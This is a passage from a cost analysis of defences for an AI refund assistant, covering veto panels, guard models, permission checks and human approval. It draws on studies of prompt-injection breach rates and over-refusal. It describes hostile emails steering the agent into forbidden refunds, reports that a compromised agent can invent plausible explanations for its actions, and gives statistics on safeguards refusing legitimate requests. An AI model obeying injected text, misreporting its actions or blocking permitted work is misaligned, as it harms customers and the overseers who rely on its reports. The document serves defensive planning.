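A veto panel can reject a refund as soon as one model rejects it, but it can pay only after the slower model has finished. If each model independently takes more than five seconds on 5% of emails, a panel running both at once will take more than five seconds on 9.75%. Running B only after A proposes a refund adds B's whole response time, but only for those emails.

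A few extra seconds hardly matter when the customer has sent an email, but they matter more in a live chat. A small guard model has an advantage there, since the prompt-only guard that Cai and colleagues tested took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Anthropic also sells a faster mode of Opus 5.5 at twice the normal price, which would add $22,000 a month. It charges half price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, so a retailer whose customers can wait for their refunds could run the second check this way.

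Adding a second developer can increase or reduce downtime. Suppose each service is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, and their outages are independent. If every email needs both models, the assistant will be unavailable for about 7.2 hours. If either model can answer alone, it will be unavailable for about one minute, but neither model can veto the other while one service is down. If B checks only proposed refunds, its outages delay about 250 of the 50,000 refunds and don't affect other emails. The one-minute figure is a best case because a shared gateway can take both models offline at once.

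Most of the cost of testing is labour. Sending 200 hostile emails five times to both models costs about $31 at the prices above, but someone has to prepare the test, read the disputed results and decide whether to accept the update. If each developer releases four versions a year and each test takes 20 hours, model B adds 80 hours a year. Two adaptive exercises a year, each needing two more one-person teams for 40 hours per team, add another 160. At $75 an hour, those 240 hours cost $18,000 a year, or $1,500 a month. That is more than three times the cost of using Grok to check the proposed refunds.

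### Why a veto panel refuses more harmless requests

A harmless request has to satisfy every member of a veto panel, so the panel's false refusal rate is

A's rate + B's rate − rate at which both refuse.

If A wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate refunds and B 3%, the panel will refuse between 3% and 5% of them, or 1,500 to 2,500 out of 50,000. The lower figure applies if B refuses everything that A refuses, and the higher one if they never refuse the same request. A partner that judges requests very differently from A may therefore stop more attacks but also block more legitimate refunds. Refusal fallback blocks only the legitimate refunds that both models refuse, at most 2% here, so organisations are tempted to use it despite its weaker security.

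In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals for their seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. They counted any unanswered harmless prompt as a false refusal, whether a safeguard blocked it or Vicuna itself refused.

| Set-up | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
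|---|---|---|
| Vicuna without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model only | 26% | 35% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal only | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The prediction counts a prompt as refused if any safeguard caused a refusal when tested alone. The assembled stack refused all of those matched prompts and another 23 that had passed every separate test. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between components. The system prompt and the aggregator both alter what reaches Vicuna, so other components can receive different inputs than they did when tested alone.

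Those are safeguards around one model, and panels of models from several developers shouldn't be expected to reach 83%. If models A and B read the original email separately, neither changes what the other receives, so adding up their separate refusals should predict the panel's rate well, apart from random variation in their answers. The prediction becomes unreliable again if B reads A's summary or A revises its answer after an objection.

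The prompts also make the rates higher than most businesses would see, because the researchers chose harmless requests that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones, and few customers write such emails. But the retailer can't rely on a supplier's low figure either. The researchers set one classifier's threshold to block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, and it then blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts.

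A system can have a low breach rate and still be useless. With the seven safeguards in place, none of 300 attack attempts on Llama 2 succeeded, but the same setup refused all 500 harmless prompts. Without any safeguards, Llama 2 already refused half of the matched prompts.

Anthropic's checker in Claude Code, which judges proposed actions, provides a more relevant figure for the refund assistant. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a checker would block 200 of the retailer's 50,000 legitimate refunds. The rate for refunds may differ, because the actions were programming commands and the agent and checker came from the same developer. The retailer can measure the rate for its own pair of models by replaying 5,000 refunds that it knows were legitimate, which would cost about $45 with Grok as the checker. If Grok objected to 20 of them, the 95% interval for its false refusal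 rate would be roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

The retailer can send vetoed refunds to staff instead of rejecting them. If each decision takes three minutes and staff time costs $30 an hour, handling 200 vetoed refunds a month would cost $300. Those customers would wait longer, but most would still get their money.

### Other ways to spend the money

**A more robust single model.** In the 2026 injection competition, the most vulnerable model's breach rate was 17 times that of the most robust. Adding a second model could rarely offer as large an improvement as replacing the most vulnerable model with the most robust one. A higher price doesn't guarantee robustness, though. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but highly vulnerable.

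Infostart's *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026), a Hungarian news report from November, gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 for input and $40 for output. Handling the retailer's email with Fable would cost $44,000 a month, compared with $22,000 for Opus 5.5 and $27,500 for Opus 5. The extra $22,000 over Opus 5.5 may buy better answers, but it is worth paying for security only if Fable does better on the retailer's own attack tests.

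A **dedicated guard model** is cheap and quick, and can come from the same developer as the main model, but its protection depends heavily on the attacker. The guard in the August study reduced one attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but another's only from 22% to 19%. It also blocked harmless prompts, as the table above shows. A guard is therefore easiest to justify against copied attacks, which the retailer can collect and test. It may add very little against someone who rewrites emails until one gets through.

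**Narrower permissions.** Payment software that checks the order and payment records before sending a refund could stop most forbidden ones, however persuasive the email was. The check has no per-token cost, and its rules stay the same when the model version changes.

Limiting an agent's permissions can't prevent all misuse, because a breached model can still misuse the tools it is allowed to use, as Paul and Nandy's experiment showed. For the injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read while sorting an inbox. An agent that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read. Limits can also miss a refund for an item that the customer falsely describes as broken, because the amount, order and delivery date can all be valid.

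**Human approval of large refunds.** Suppose 2,000 refunds a month exceed €100. Checking each one for three minutes would take staff 100 hours and cost $3,000. The checks would limit the largest losses but wouldn't affect attackers who ask for €40. Having staff approve all 50,000 refunds would cost $75,000.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that a compromised agent can invent a plausible explanation for what it did, and that its activity logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The person approving a refund should therefore see the order record and the customer's email as well as model A's summary.

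**Keeping untrusted text away from decisions.** The retailer could have a model with no tools read each email and fill in a short form with the order number, the reason for the refund and the amount requested. Ordinary software would check the form and decide what to do. An instruction in the email to change a delivery address or reveal another customer's details would not be passed on, because the form has no field for it. The email can still give a false reason, so for refunds alone this design may stop few attacks that the payment software would miss. Its main advantage is protecting the assistant's other actions.

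Limiting the model to filling in a form makes the system less flexible. For example, a complaint about two damaged items from different orders may not fit the form, so a member of staff has to take over. Dziemian and colleagues include system-level defences in their survey of proposals, but caution that adaptive attackers and human testers keep getting past proposed defences. Testers should also attack the form-filling model, looking for false values that the software accepts.

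### A decision table for the refund assistant

The table compares these options for a retailer that starts with Opus 5.5 and no other check. A dagger (†) marks a number that is assumed or calculated from an assumption. The main assumptions are:

- Attackers send 1,000† hostile emails a month, and 1%† succeed, causing ten† forbidden refunds that average €40†, one† of them above €100, with a euro counted as a dollar†.
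- Customers are due 50,000† legitimate refunds a month.
- Of the attacks that breach Opus once, 60%† also breach Grok, and 60%† breach Opus on a second run. The rates in the injection competition were 44–81% for other models and at least 50% for repeats.
- An added model blocks 0.4%† of legitimate refunds, and a second run of Opus blocks 0.2%†.
- Adding a different model costs $1,500† a month in testing. The payment software takes 120 hours† to build and the form-based design 240†, at $75† an hour, spread over a year†.

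| Change | Breaches avoided, of 10† | Harmless refunds blocked | Extra monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 must also approve each refund | 4† | 200† | $1,950† |
| Opus 5.5 must approve each refund twice | 4† | 100† | $1,100† |
| A guard model reads each email behind a proposed refund | 1–10† | 200† | $1,520† |
| Fable 5.2 replaces Opus 5.5, if it halves the breach rate† | 5† | 0† | $22,000† |
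| Payment software checks the order records | 8† | 50† | $750† |
| Staff approve refunds above €100† | 1† | 0†, but 2,000† wait | $3,000† |
| A model without tools fills in a form and software decides | 8† | 500† | $1,500† |

The guard's range comes from applying the two reductions in the August study to the ten breaches, and its charge is based on the price of Haiku 5.5. The 500 refunds in the last row are the 1%† of cases that don't fit the form. The rows can't be added together, because two defences may stop the same attack.

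With these numbers, Grok's veto costs about $490 for each breach it prevents, a second run of Opus $275, and the payment software $94. None pays for itself when a breach costs €40. Because the costs hardly change with the number of attacks, each would pay for itself at a high enough volume, about 2,300 hostile emails a month for the payment software, 6,900 for the second run and 12,200 for Grok. If a breach cost €1,000, Grok's veto would already be worth its price at 1,000 hostile emails.

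The cost of preventing each breach also depends on the order in which the retailer adds defences. Once the payment software has stopped eight of the ten breaches, only two remain for Grok to stop. If 60% of those also get past Grok, it prevents 0.8 breaches a month, at about $2,400 each.

Monthly averages leave out the rare jailbreak that works every time and spreads widely. Suppose 5,000 people used one against Opus before the retailer noticed, and the retailer lost $200,000. If Grok's veto had a 40% chance of stopping that text, it would save $80,000 on average, enough to cover its cost if such an event happened at least once every 41 months. If the payment software already blocked 80% of those refunds, the event would have to happen about once every eight months for the veto to cover its cost.
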